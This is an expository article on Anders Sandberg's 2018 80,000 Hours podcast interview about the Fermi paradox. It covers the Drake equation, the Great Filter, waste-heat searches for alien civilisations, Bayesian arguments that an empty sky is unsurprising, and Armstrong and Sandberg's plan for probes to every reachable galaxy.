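# Anders Sandberg on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (2018): the Fermi Paradox, Sleeping Aliens and Settling the Universe

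## The episode and the question it asks

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is an interview programme about the world's most pressing problems and how listeners can use their careers to work on them. On 8 May 2018 Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris published its twenty-ninth episode, *Where are the aliens?*, in which Wiblin interviews Anders Sandberg. Sandberg was then a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied big-picture questions about civilisation. He has a doctorate from Stockholm University on neural network models of memory, and he works on low-probability, high-impact risks and the very long-range future. Most of the episode is about why we see no sign of alien civilisations and what humans should conclude from this about their own prospects. Sandberg presents a probability calculation that makes the absence unsurprising, and a hypothesis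 that advanced civilisations are asleep until the universe gets colder. In between, he explains how humanity could settle every galaxy within reach.

The recording was long enough for two episodes. The second half, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, came out as episode 33 on 29 May 2018 and covers separate topics, including ageing and cryonics.

Wiblin opens the discussion of aliens with a paper that he says Sandberg and Toby Ord had recently published. The preprint, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, is dated 8 June 2018, a month after the episode, and has a third author whom Wiblin doesn't mention, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and then declined to renew its staff's contracts. Sandberg was still at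 his current workplace, the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, in September 2026, according to IT-säkerhetspodden, a Swedish podcast on computer security.

### The Fermi paradox and the Drake equation

Sandberg tells Wiblin that the question "does the silence of the sky foretell our doom?" drew him and his co-authors to the subject. The silence might mean that life or intelligence hardly ever gets started, in which case humans are lucky and rather alone. It might also mean that civilisations arise often and then die, in which case humans should expect to die out too.

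The puzzle goes back to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" Sandberg counts about 300 billion stars in the Milky Way and many hundreds of billions of galaxies in the observable universe, so even a small chance of a civilisation per star ought to produce many civilisations. (He accepts Wiblin's guess of 10^20 stars in total, but his two figures multiply to more than 10^22.) Most published estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years, and the galaxy is billions of years old, so civilisations have also had time to spread.

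Sandberg and colleagues distinguish the Fermi observation, that nobody has found a sign of an alien civilisation, from the Fermi paradox, the conflict between that observation and the expectation of many civilisations. The paradox disappears if the expectation was unsound. People who keep the expectation have to explain the lack of signs some other way, for example by supposing that civilisations hide or destroy themselves. Such explanations must apply to almost every civilisation. If a million civilisations had arisen and 99% of them had destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain, and we should still see signs of them.

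The expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which bears the name of the astronomer Frank Drake and estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

- $R_*$ is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- $f_p$ is the fraction of stars that have planets.
- $n_e$ is the number of habitable planets in each system that has planets.
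- $f_l$ is the fraction of habitable planets on which life arises.
- $f_i$ is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence develops.
- $f_c$ is the fraction of intelligent civilisations that others could detect.
- $L$ is the average number of years for which such a civilisation stays detectable.

Multiplying the first six factors together gives the number of new detectable civilisations per year. Multiplying that rate by how long each civilisation lasts gives the number that exist at any one time, much as multiplying a town's yearly births by the average lifespan gives its population. This works only if the rate holds steady.

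Suppose that ten stars form each year, all of them have planets, and one system in ten has a habitable planet. If life, intelligence and detectable technology always follow, one civilisation appears each year and N equals L. If each civilisation lasts 10,000 years, N is 10,000. Changing one guess, so that life arises on only one habitable planet in 10,000, reduces N to one.

Sandberg says the equation's users fall into two schools, which he calls an internal joke among people who search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). One school gets thousands or millions of civilisations and hopes to talk to a "galactic club". The other gets roughly one, which is us. The preprint labels these schools "N ≈ L" and "N ≈ 1". Published estimates run from 0.0003 to 100 million, and Sandberg and colleagues note that the answer seems to depend heavily on whether its author is an optimist. Astronomers can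 measure the first two factors fairly well. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how often life begins or how long a technological civilisation lasts (L), which is the factor that people who worry about human survival care about most.

### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson did the most to link silent skies with human doom. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) starts from humanity's future and reasons backwards. He gives humans a better than one in a thousand chance of reaching an "explosive" point within a million years, after which their descendants would spread at close to the speed of light and use most of the matter and energy they reached. A few colonists would be enough, even without a consensus to expand, and those who expand would soon outnumber those who stay at home. Sandberg jokes on the podcast that every civilisation might discover something like World of Warcraft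 and succumb to it. Hanson had answered this twenty years earlier, arguing that even virtual-reality addicts will want more mass and energy to run better computers.

An expansion of that kind would be hard to miss, because colonists might turn asteroids into solar collectors or take stars apart. But astronomers explain nearby stars and other galaxies very well by lifeless physical processes, so Hanson infers that no civilisation whose light could have reached us has passed the explosive point.

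He then lists nine steps on the way there:

1. a suitable star system
2. a molecule that reproduces itself, such as RNA
3. simple cells
4. complex cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
9. the colonisation explosion

Among something like 10^21 stars, none has made it to the end of the path. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes the path so improbable. Sandberg says that one of the transitions must have a very, very low probability. Hanson's wording is "one or more", and the difference matters a little, because seven steps at one in a thousand each would leave about one success among 10^21 stars without any single step being extremely improbable.

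The filter is early if humanity has already passed it and late if it lies ahead. Biologists have plausible stories in which each past step was not especially hard, and technological optimists have a plausible story in which humans go on to settle the galaxy. Hanson argues that the two groups cannot both be right, because the easier the past steps were, the less likely humanity is to get any further.

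Life on Earth began within about 0.5 to 0.9 billion years of the planet's cooling, but this early start is weak evidence that life is common. Hanson explains why with a model of lock-picking. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The attempt nearly always fails. When all five locks do open in time, the two easy ones take about their usual time, but the three hard ones take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, even though the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. Similarly, observers only find themselves on planets where every step towards their existence succeeded, so even a nearly impossible step would look quick to them. Hanson also finds about five roughly equal gaps between major changes in the fossil record, which fits a series of hard steps, though he concedes that some of the changes coincide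 with outside events such as the rise of oxygen.

In *Where Are They?* (2008), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, hoped that probes to Mars would find no life and no fossils, because finding either would make it more likely that the filter is still ahead of us. Most people find this hope perverse. If life had begun independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have begun millions of times across the galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the filter. Finding bacteria would still leave later candidates in our past, such as the evolution of complex cells from simple ones, which took some 1.8 billion years and as far as anyone knows happened only once. A fossil trilobite would rule out many of those candidates as well, and a vertebrate nearly all of them. The argument requires independent origins, since microbes that had travelled between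 Earth and Mars on a meteorite would count as only one.

Bostrom also argues that a late filter would have to be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, and that it would have to strike virtually every civilisation. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do not qualify because some civilisations would escape them by luck. His best candidate is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that destroys almost all of them. Hanson (2021) later extended the reasoning beyond Mars and stated the conclusion in his title, *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*.

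### What astronomers have looked for

All of this depends on the Fermi observation. The searches behind it differ greatly in reach, and radio searches cover the least. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that the typical radiation of present-day humanity would be detectable from 18 parsecs (about 59 light years) away, and special transmissions such as the Arecibo message from 30 to 1,470 parsecs. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a civilisation like ours could be almost anywhere in it without our noticing.

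On the podcast Sandberg cites a search on a far larger scale, the Ĝ (G-hat) survey, which appears in the transcript as "jay hat". The name is short for Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology. Astronomers used it to look for Type III civilisations, which use most of a galaxy's starlight, presumably by surrounding stars with swarms of solar collectors known as Dyson spheres. The energy a civilisation uses has to leave again as heat, even in a galaxy whose stars have gone dark, as Wiblin pictures it, so the astronomers look for an unusual glow in the mid-infrared.

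On the podcast, Sandberg recalls a survey of 500,000 galaxies that found no supercivilisations, a much stronger claim than the survey supports. His own preprint gives the figure as 100,000, which matches the survey. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, used the WISE space telescope and found no galaxy in which a civilisation turns more than 85% of the starlight into mid-infrared heat. Fifty galaxies were bright enough to be consistent with more than 50%. Dust around newborn stars produces the same kind of glow, so these galaxies are not promising candidates, but they mean the survey could not exclude a civilisation that used a third of its galaxy's light.

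Two searches from 2026 set lower limits. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, estimated how much waste heat each of 19,617 nearby galaxies could contain if machines produced all of its mid-infrared light. The typical upper limit was 1.7% to 2.9% of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. They conclude that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies could be turning 21% or more of that amount of starlight into heat at around room temperature.

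The most recent search, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026), covers only 129 galaxies but models each in detail. Curtis and colleagues object that Huang and colleagues' method can set an upper limit on waste heat but cannot detect it, that it uses the Milky Way's brightness instead of each galaxy's own, and that it discards the galaxies whose colours most resemble those of a Type III host. They instead fit each galaxy's stars, dust, central black hole and possible Dyson spheres together, across 24 wavelength bands. To test this method, they added artificial waste heat to real data 1,419 times. They could detect a civilisation using 4 to 5% of the starlight in a galaxy where few new stars are forming, but in a spiral with active star formation it had to use about 20%. None of the 129 galaxies required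 Dyson spheres to fit the data. Because the sample is so small, the result shows only that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have a quarter of their starlight captured by collectors, at 95% confidence.

These surveys provide direct evidence about the last of Hanson's nine steps but hardly any about the eighth. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbour of the Milky Way, who uses their method to search the thousand or so stars around the Sun. Even if each of those stars had a civilisation at humanity's present scale, their combined waste heat would be too faint to detect by a factor of about 10^17.

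## Why an empty sky need not be surprising

In Wiblin and Harris's episode, Sandberg blames the expectation of many civilisations on careless handling of uncertainty. People who use the Drake equation readily admit that they are guessing at several of its factors, but they then multiply their best guesses into a single number that does not reflect how unsure they were.

### A toy example

Sandberg and colleagues show the effect with an invented equation. Nine factors multiply together to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely, and none depends on the others. The midpoint of each range is 0.1, so the point estimate is 0.1 multiplied by itself nine times, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is

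$$(1 - 10^{-9})^{10^{11}} \approx e^{-100} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-44}$$

Anyone who trusted this number and then saw an empty galaxy would have a real paradox. (On air Sandberg uses 300 billion stars and gets 300 civilisations.)

A computer can pick each of the nine factors at random from its range and multiply them together. When this is repeated many times, the galaxy comes out empty 21% of the time.

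The average is still 100 civilisations per galaxy, but a few very crowded galaxies, with up to 51,200 civilisations, raise it well above the typical draw. Half of the draws give fewer than nine, and more than four in five give fewer than 100. If three of the nine factors are 0.02 instead of 0.1, the expected number drops from 100 to 0.8. The chance of an empty galaxy depends on how often the product gets that small, which the average doesn't show. Sandberg calls the resulting one-in-five chance of being alone "a very high probability", but it is high only compared with 10^-44.

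### Two calculations with the real equation

The first real calculation uses disagreement in the literature as a measure of uncertainty. Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of published estimates, picked one at random for each of the seven factors, and multiplied them. They repeated this many times, so one author's star formation rate could be combined with another's guess about the origin of life. In the second calculation they replaced the published values with their own judgement of how uncertain each factor is. For most factors they chose a range in which every power of ten is equally likely (a log-uniform distribution). The ranges include 1 to 100 for star formation, 0.001 to 1 for the evolution of intelligence, and 100 to 10 billion years for the lifetime of a detectable civilisation.

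| | Published estimates, recombined | Authors' own ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Mean N | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median N | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that N is below 1 | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that N is below 10^-10 | 10% | 38% |

N is an expected number, so a galaxy with an N of 1 still has a 37% chance of being empty. Sandberg and colleagues use the chance that N is below 1 as a stand-in for the chance that we are alone in the galaxy, because the two differ by only about one percentage point. They likewise use the chance that N is below 10^-10 for the chance that we are alone in the observable universe. That threshold fits about ten billion galaxies like the Milky Way, far fewer than the "many hundreds of billions" Sandberg mentions in the interview. A stricter threshold would lower the 38% by only a percentage point or two.

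On the podcast, Sandberg gives the results of the first calculation as 20 to 30% for the galaxy and about 8% for the visible universe. The difference between that 8% and the preprint's 10% matters little, since the preprint's interval runs from 0.2% to 20%. He adds that the estimates come from optimists, because people who think the search is a waste of time rarely write papers about it.

The low values in that literature are not very trustworthy either. Fodor (2020), in *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved*, traced the lowest estimates for the origin of life and of intelligence back to their sources. Fodor could check six of them and found that the preprint had misreported four. One of these came from an argument that alien probes would be here if aliens existed, so it assumes the observation the calculation is supposed to make unsurprising. The 10% figure depends heavily on extreme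 values of this kind, and the second calculation is more important.

### Where the 38% comes from

Nearly all of the second result comes from one factor, the fraction of habitable planets on which life arises. When Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, they still got a 41% chance of being alone in the galaxy and a 32% chance of being alone in the observable universe.

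They calculate the fraction from a rate of abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter:

$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}$$

Here λ is the number of times life begins per unit of volume and time, V is the volume of suitable chemical material on the planet, and t is the time available. The product λVt is the expected number of origins of life per planet. The time might be ten million years if life can begin only during a rare geological episode, or it might be ten billion years. The volume is uncertain by a factor of at least 10²⁰, because the chemistry might work throughout an ocean or only in thin films near volcanic heat where the right molecules concentrate.

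The rate λ is far more uncertain. If life can begin only when a long molecule assembles in one of a few working arrangements, the waiting time grows exponentially with the molecule's length, so modest uncertainty about the length makes the time enormously uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with protein folding. A medium-sized protein folding at random would need more than 10^200 times the age of the universe to reach the right shape. Real proteins fold within seconds, but only because evolution has selected sequences that fold easily, and there was no evolution before life began.

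Sandberg also suggests that a simple genetic system might arise easily but be too rigid to produce anything more complex than bacteria. The preprint counts only life that can evolve further, so this possibility adds uncertainty to the same factor.

The authors put the total uncertainty at 200 orders of magnitude or more, though Sandberg says "a hundred" on the podcast. They represent it with a bell curve over powers of ten, centred on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. About half of the probability therefore falls where life is almost inevitable on a habitable planet. The other half extends down to rates so low that life would be unlikely to arise even among 10^22 stars. Moving the centre up by ten orders of magnitude makes little difference because the lower tail is much longer than that.

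### What seeing no one adds

Up to this point the probabilities ignore the fact that the sky looks empty. Bayes' rule brings it in:

$$P(N \mid \text{no detection}) = \frac{P(\text{no detection} \mid N)\,P(N)}{P(\text{no detection})}$$

Values of N that would probably have led to a detection lose probability, and the rest gain it. How much they gain depends on what counts as the observation. If it is that no civilisation exists within a distance d of Earth, and V is now the volume of the galaxy, then

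$$P(\text{no detection} \mid N) = e^{-4\pi (N/V) d^3/3}$$

The preprint prints one minus this expression, which is the chance of having at least one neighbour within that distance. This looks like a slip in the printed formula only, since the results move in the right direction. Sandberg and colleagues compare four versions of the observation:

| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
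|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 18 parsecs | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in the Ĝ survey | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The Ĝ row assumes an even chance that it is possible for a civilisation to take over a galaxy's starlight. It also assumes that, if it is possible, 1% of civilisations do it. The last row assumes that civilisations spread and that we would notice if they had arrived. For anyone who doubts this, the rows near the top of the table are more appropriate. If we fail to notice aliens for a systematic reason, the right figure lies between the values before and after the update.

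### Does the prior assume the answer?

Fodor objects that the result follows almost automatically from the method. A fraction cannot be larger than one but can be arbitrarily close to zero, so every added doubt extends the range downwards. If chemists thought of another way for life to begin, the range of possible rates would widen and the estimated chance of life would fall, even though another route can only make life more likely.

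Fodor also reran the model with a log-uniform range for the origin of life, taken from the literature like the ranges for the other factors. The chance of being alone in the galaxy was almost unchanged at 50%, but the chance of being alone in the observable universe fell to 0.004%. Narrowing the preprint's own bell curve, with everything else unchanged, also lowers the chance of being alone in the observable universe. It is roughly 25% with a standard deviation of 20 orders of magnitude, about 10% with 10 orders, and about 1% with 5. An empty galaxy is therefore unsurprising on modest assumptions, but an empty universe is unsurprising only if extremely low rates are taken seriously.

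The best reply is that the paradox depends on a lower limit on these rates, and nobody has established one. Fodor's preferred model assumes such a limit, with life arising on at least 1% of habitable planets. It gives a 6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and practically none that we are alone in the universe. The 1% is based partly on a 2002 calculation by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis, who inferred from life's early start on Earth that the probability of life on similar planets is at least 13%, with 95% confidence. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, had already shown that this calculation is flawed because it starts by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This seemingly neutral assumption amounts to being 99.9% sure, before looking at any evidence, that the probability is above one in a thousand.

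Every choice of prior affects the conclusion. *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023) compares three for the probability that life arises on a suitable planet. A uniform prior favours values near one, a prior proportional to 1/p² favours values near zero, and the log-uniform prior gives each order of magnitude the same weight. Some authors use wider priors than Sandberg and colleagues. The physicist Max Tegmark treated every order of magnitude for the distance between civilisations as equally likely. Only six orders separate the size of our galaxy from that of the observable universe, so the nearest neighbour probably lies beyond the observable universe. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, proposed a different prior, which gives only a 19% chance at the outset that life begins quickly. Sandberg and colleagues' distribution is fairly optimistic by comparison,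 with about even odds that life is nearly inevitable.

### Evidence on life and intelligence

"Evidence will always beat any amount of whiteboard calculations," Sandberg tells Wiblin, and some has arrived since. The most direct challenge to a very low rate of abiogenesis is Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, compares two hypotheses, that life starts quickly on a planet like Earth and that it starts slowly. He allows for the fact that a late start would have left no time for us to evolve. With present estimates, the odds in favour of a quick start are at least

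$$\frac{T}{2t_L}$$

where T is the time for which Earth can support life, about 5.3 billion years, and t_L is the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), Kipping had found odds of only about 3 to 1 from microfossils and 9 to 1 from more disputed carbon traces. Then a 2024 study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, only 200 million years after the oceans formed. This raises the odds to 13 to 1. They stay at 10 to 1 or better for any remaining lifetime of the biosphere, even if an unknown civilisation had already existed in the Cambrian.

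Applied to the preprint's prior, with the other factors unchanged, these odds would cut the chance of being alone in the galaxy from 52% to about 16%, and in the observable universe from 38% to about 5%. Neither outcome would be shocking, but being alone in the observable universe would no longer be a leading possibility. Kipping warns that the 2024 date may not hold up and that planets like Earth may be rare.

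Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, conclude that life's early start does not rule out life being very rare. Much of their disagreement with Kipping is about how to treat the date of the earliest evidence of life. Kipping treats it as the latest time life could have begun, so an almost instant origin fits perfectly. Brewer and colleagues treat it as the time life began, half a billion years in, which counts against an almost instant origin as well as a slow one. In the simplest version of their model, the best-fitting rate for life's origin makes the observed date only about three times as likely as a rate close to zero does. Kipping's treatment seems more natural, because the first surviving traces of life are bound to be later than its origin.

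Even if life starts easily, intelligence may not follow. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues looked at four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They assumed that each has a constant chance per unit of time once the previous one has occurred, and gave the average waiting time for each a log-uniform prior with an upper limit of 10^10 billion years. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, correcting for the fact that we could exist only on a planet where every transition happened in time.

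The table shows the probability they gave, before and after the update, to rates at which an Earth-like planet has a reasonable chance of producing intelligence. A chance of 10^-24 is roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

| Transitions in the model | Chance above 1%: before | after | Chance above 10^-24: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 94% | 68% |
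| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 84% | 30% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 71% | 11% |

The dates are evidence against fast rates, because a step that took a billion years probably does not have an average waiting time of a few million. But the dates would be much the same whether a step was hard or nearly impossible, as in Hanson's lock-picking example. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the weight given to extremely long waits depends only on the prior. The three-step model would need an upper limit of about 40 billion years per step to give even a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than one in ten chance on an Earth-like planet, and they consider that limit unreasonably strict. Their result also depends on not treating our own existence as evidence that observers are common. If it is, extremely slow rates are ruled out entirely.

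Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that any of the steps were improbable. A step that seems to have happened once may have happened several times, but all but one of the lineages died out. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis about 100 million years ago, much as an ancestor of plants and algae had done earlier. Biologists long thought that ancestor was the only complex cell to have done so. Only three such species of amoeba are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would have recognised them. The first lineage to take a step may also prevent others from following, by filling the available niche or by changing the environment.

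Mills and colleagues attribute the late appearance of intelligent life on Earth to the slow rise of oxygen. Humans need at least 53 to 59% of the present oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of Earth's history.

This is a serious alternative, but it does not show that intelligence is common. Mills and colleagues say that they have not refuted the hard-steps model, and if the rise of oxygen was itself a lucky event, intelligence is still improbable, but because of geology rather than biology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested a version of their model in which the last two transitions had to wait for oxygen. Faster rates became more likely, but over 60% of the probability remained on rates that give intelligence less than a one in 10^12 chance. The fossil record alone cannot settle the question. A second,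 independent origin of life or of complex cells would be much stronger evidence, because it would rule out extremely long waiting times for that step.

### Sandberg's caution about long arguments

Sandberg is wary of relying on calculations like these. He tells Wiblin that people get even the simplest operations right less than 99% of the time, so a long argument almost certainly contains a mistake. At 99% per step, an argument with a hundred steps has a 37% chance of having no errors. He would rather have several independent arguments that reach the same conclusion, even if some of them are messy.

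He had worked on this problem with Toby Ord and the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand in *Probing the Improbable*. If A means that an argument is sound and X is the event whose probability someone wants to know, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Their example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Suppose a safety analysis puts the risk at one in a billion billion billion, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a million. The total risk is then about one in a hundred million, almost all of it from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

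One such analysis relied on the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. Sandberg noted that nobody would be here to comment if they had, so the argument needs further evidence, such as the Moon's survival. He accepted most of the safety arguments and did not oppose running the collider, but he criticized the method.

The formula also applies to the Fermi paradox. The toy example's 3.7 × 10^-44 holds only if all nine midpoints are right. If there is a 1% chance that they are not, and a 20% chance of an empty galaxy in that case, the probability of seeing no one rises to 0.2%. The same correction lowers Sandberg and colleagues' most confident figure, a 99.6% probability that we are alone in the galaxy. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that the argument from settlement fails, and who falls back on 52% if it does, should be about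 90% sure that we are alone.

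## What being alone would mean for survival and expansion

In Wiblin and Harris's episode, Sandberg concludes that the absence of visible aliens probably doesn't mean humanity is doomed, because the Great Filter is more likely to be early than late. He compares the factors of the Drake equation to a series of springs. Compressing the series moves the floppy springs a lot and the stiff ones hardly at all. Similarly, seeing no aliens should lower our estimates of all the factors, but it should most lower the estimate of how often life arises on habitable planets, which is by far the most uncertain.

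Sandberg and colleagues calculated how far two of the springs move under each version of the observation:

| Observation | Median fraction of habitable planets with life | Median lifespan of a civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.64 | 1,000,000 years |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 0.09 | 860,000 years |
| No civilisation within 18 parsecs | 3 × 10^-6 | 450,000 years |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in the Ĝ survey | 4 × 10^-19 | 900,000 years |
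| Nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 3 × 10^-38 | 1,000,000 years |

Taking the silence into account lowers the estimated fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but lowers the estimated lifespan of civilisations by a factor of about 2 at most. If life is rare enough, its rarity alone explains the silence. The sky would then look the same whether civilisations lasted a century or a billion years, so the silence is very little evidence of how long they last.

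The lifespan could not have changed in the last row because that calculation assumes that settlers stay for good. Only the rate at which civilisations arise matters there, so a late filter could appear only in f_c, the fraction of civilisations that others could detect. Sandberg and colleagues let this factor range only from 0.01 to 1, and they admit they have no clear arguments for how wide the range should be.

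They name two conditions under which their conclusion fails. One is that the uncertainty about the past steps shrinks to less than seven orders of magnitude. Kipping's evidence that life starts quickly could reduce it that far, because the preprint's range for the evolution of intelligence spans only three orders of magnitude. The case for an early filter would then depend on much wider ranges for complex cells and intelligence, like those of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues.

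The other condition is that f_c turns out to be radically uncertain. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* raises this possibility because civilisations may face an unknown number of crises before they master star travel, just as life had to meet an unknown number of conditions before it produced intelligence. But it also notes that people can foresee crises, whereas evolution has no foresight. And while the random assembly of a long molecule could easily have odds like one in 10^50, there is no known reason for survival to have odds that low.

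If the filter is early, the silent sky is no longer a reason to fear extinction, but nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are as much a reason as before. Sandberg's institute was gloomier in 2013, when Oxford University announced a paper by Sandberg and his colleague Stuart Armstrong. The announcement, *Silence in the sky*, treats the abundance of planets and the hardiness of life as worrying signs that intelligent life doesn't last long.

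### Objections to an early filter

The researcher Katja Grace uses the self-indication assumption to reach the opposite conclusion. Under this assumption, you reason as if you had been picked at random from all the observers who might have existed, so a hypothesis becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers in your situation it implies. Suppose two possible universes, both with silent skies, seem equally likely at first. In one, a single civilisation reaches our stage. In the other, a million do, and almost all of them die before they can spread. The assumption makes the second universe a million times more likely than the first. It always favours a late filter, because early filters reduce the number of civilisations like ours and late filters don't.

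The rule gives almost no weight to universes where life hardly ever arises, so it would also undo much of the previous section's argument.

Philosophers disagree about whether to accept the self-indication assumption. Under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you had been picked at random from the observers who actually exist. On this view, finding yourself in a young civilisation is no evidence that there are many of them. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, follow Bostrom in leaving our own evolution out of the evidence, but they add that the question is unsettled. Bostrom's best-known objection to self-indication is that it would make a philosopher nearly certain of whichever theory implies the most observers, before anyone had tested that theory. This is a good reason to doubt the assumption,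 but anyone who accepts it should not share Sandberg's optimism.

Verendel and Häggström's own objection is that the steps towards a visible civilisation may be correlated. They consider three probabilities: that a planet develops simple life, that simple life leads to a civilisation like ours, and that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. If the three are independent, finding simple life elsewhere lowers the estimate of the third, as Hanson and Bostrom said it would. But universes might differ in how hospitable they are to complexity of every kind. In the extreme case, where all three probabilities are equal, finding life is good news because it raises the estimates of all three.

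The same assumption makes the absence of visible civilisations a bad sign for humanity. With 10^22 planets and no visible civilisation, three equal probabilities would each have to be below roughly one in 20 million, including humanity's chance of going further. Sandberg and colleagues reply that they tested two sources of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found only modest effects. Those tests concern links between the fates of neighbouring planets, so they don't address whether the difficulty of chemistry is linked to the difficulty of survival. A better reply is that there is little reason to expect a strong link between those two difficulties. Verendel and Häggström call their extreme case "a bit too extreme", though they show that a slightly looser version gives the same result.

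### Grabby aliens

Hanson later helped develop a model in which there are many aliens, all far away. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared very early. If intelligence requires n hard steps, the chance that a planet has completed them grows as the nth power of time. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so nearly all civilisations should arise long after ours.

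Hanson and colleagues' explanation is that new civilisations face a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the space they control and leave no room in it for newcomers, so only civilisations that arise before the universe fills up can see an empty sky. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We see none because they spread at more than half the speed of light, so in most places from which we could see them, they would already have arrived and we would not exist.

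The model treats humanity as an ordinary civilisation, of which one in R becomes grabby. With six hard steps, R must be above 10,000 for even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy, and above ten million for one to be active there now, even if each lasts a million years. People who expect neighbours in the Milky Way should therefore put humanity's chance of expanding below one in 10,000. Anyone who thinks the chance is good should expect the galaxy to be empty, as Sandberg does.

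The model does not determine how large R is, so the filter could be early or late. Hanson and colleagues note that the self-indication assumption favours larger values of R in direct proportion, which matches Grace's conclusion. The model also assumes that the hard steps disputed by Mills and colleagues exist and that expansion would be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without changing the look of a galaxy much. If so, not seeing a frontier would be only weak evidence that no one is expanding.

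### Reaching every galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that if humanity survives, it could use the material and energy of one solar system to send probes to every galaxy in the reachable universe, meaning those that a probe launched now could still catch as space expands. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does and automate any task.

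The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into space, where it becomes solar collectors that beam back energy for more mining. Each cycle takes five years. Because the growth is exponential, the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years and remove most of it in the last four.

This schedule has a problem with heat, which Armstrong and Sandberg mention only as a worry about cooling the core. Lifting all of Mercury's material takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and they assume nine times as much energy goes into processing and losses. If most of that energy became heat on the planet, Mercury's surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate it away in time. Processing the material in orbit would help, as would taking thousands of years longer, which would hardly matter on a cosmic scale.

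The collectors then power the launch of replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from material at their destination. Each carries a 30-gram replicator that can land on an asteroid and start building. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this mass by comparison with nature, where a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. A more cautious design from 1980 weighed 500 tonnes. Sandberg tells Wiblin that a single probe design could work almost anywhere, because most solid surfaces in the solar system are dry gravel in very low gravity, and other systems are probably similar.

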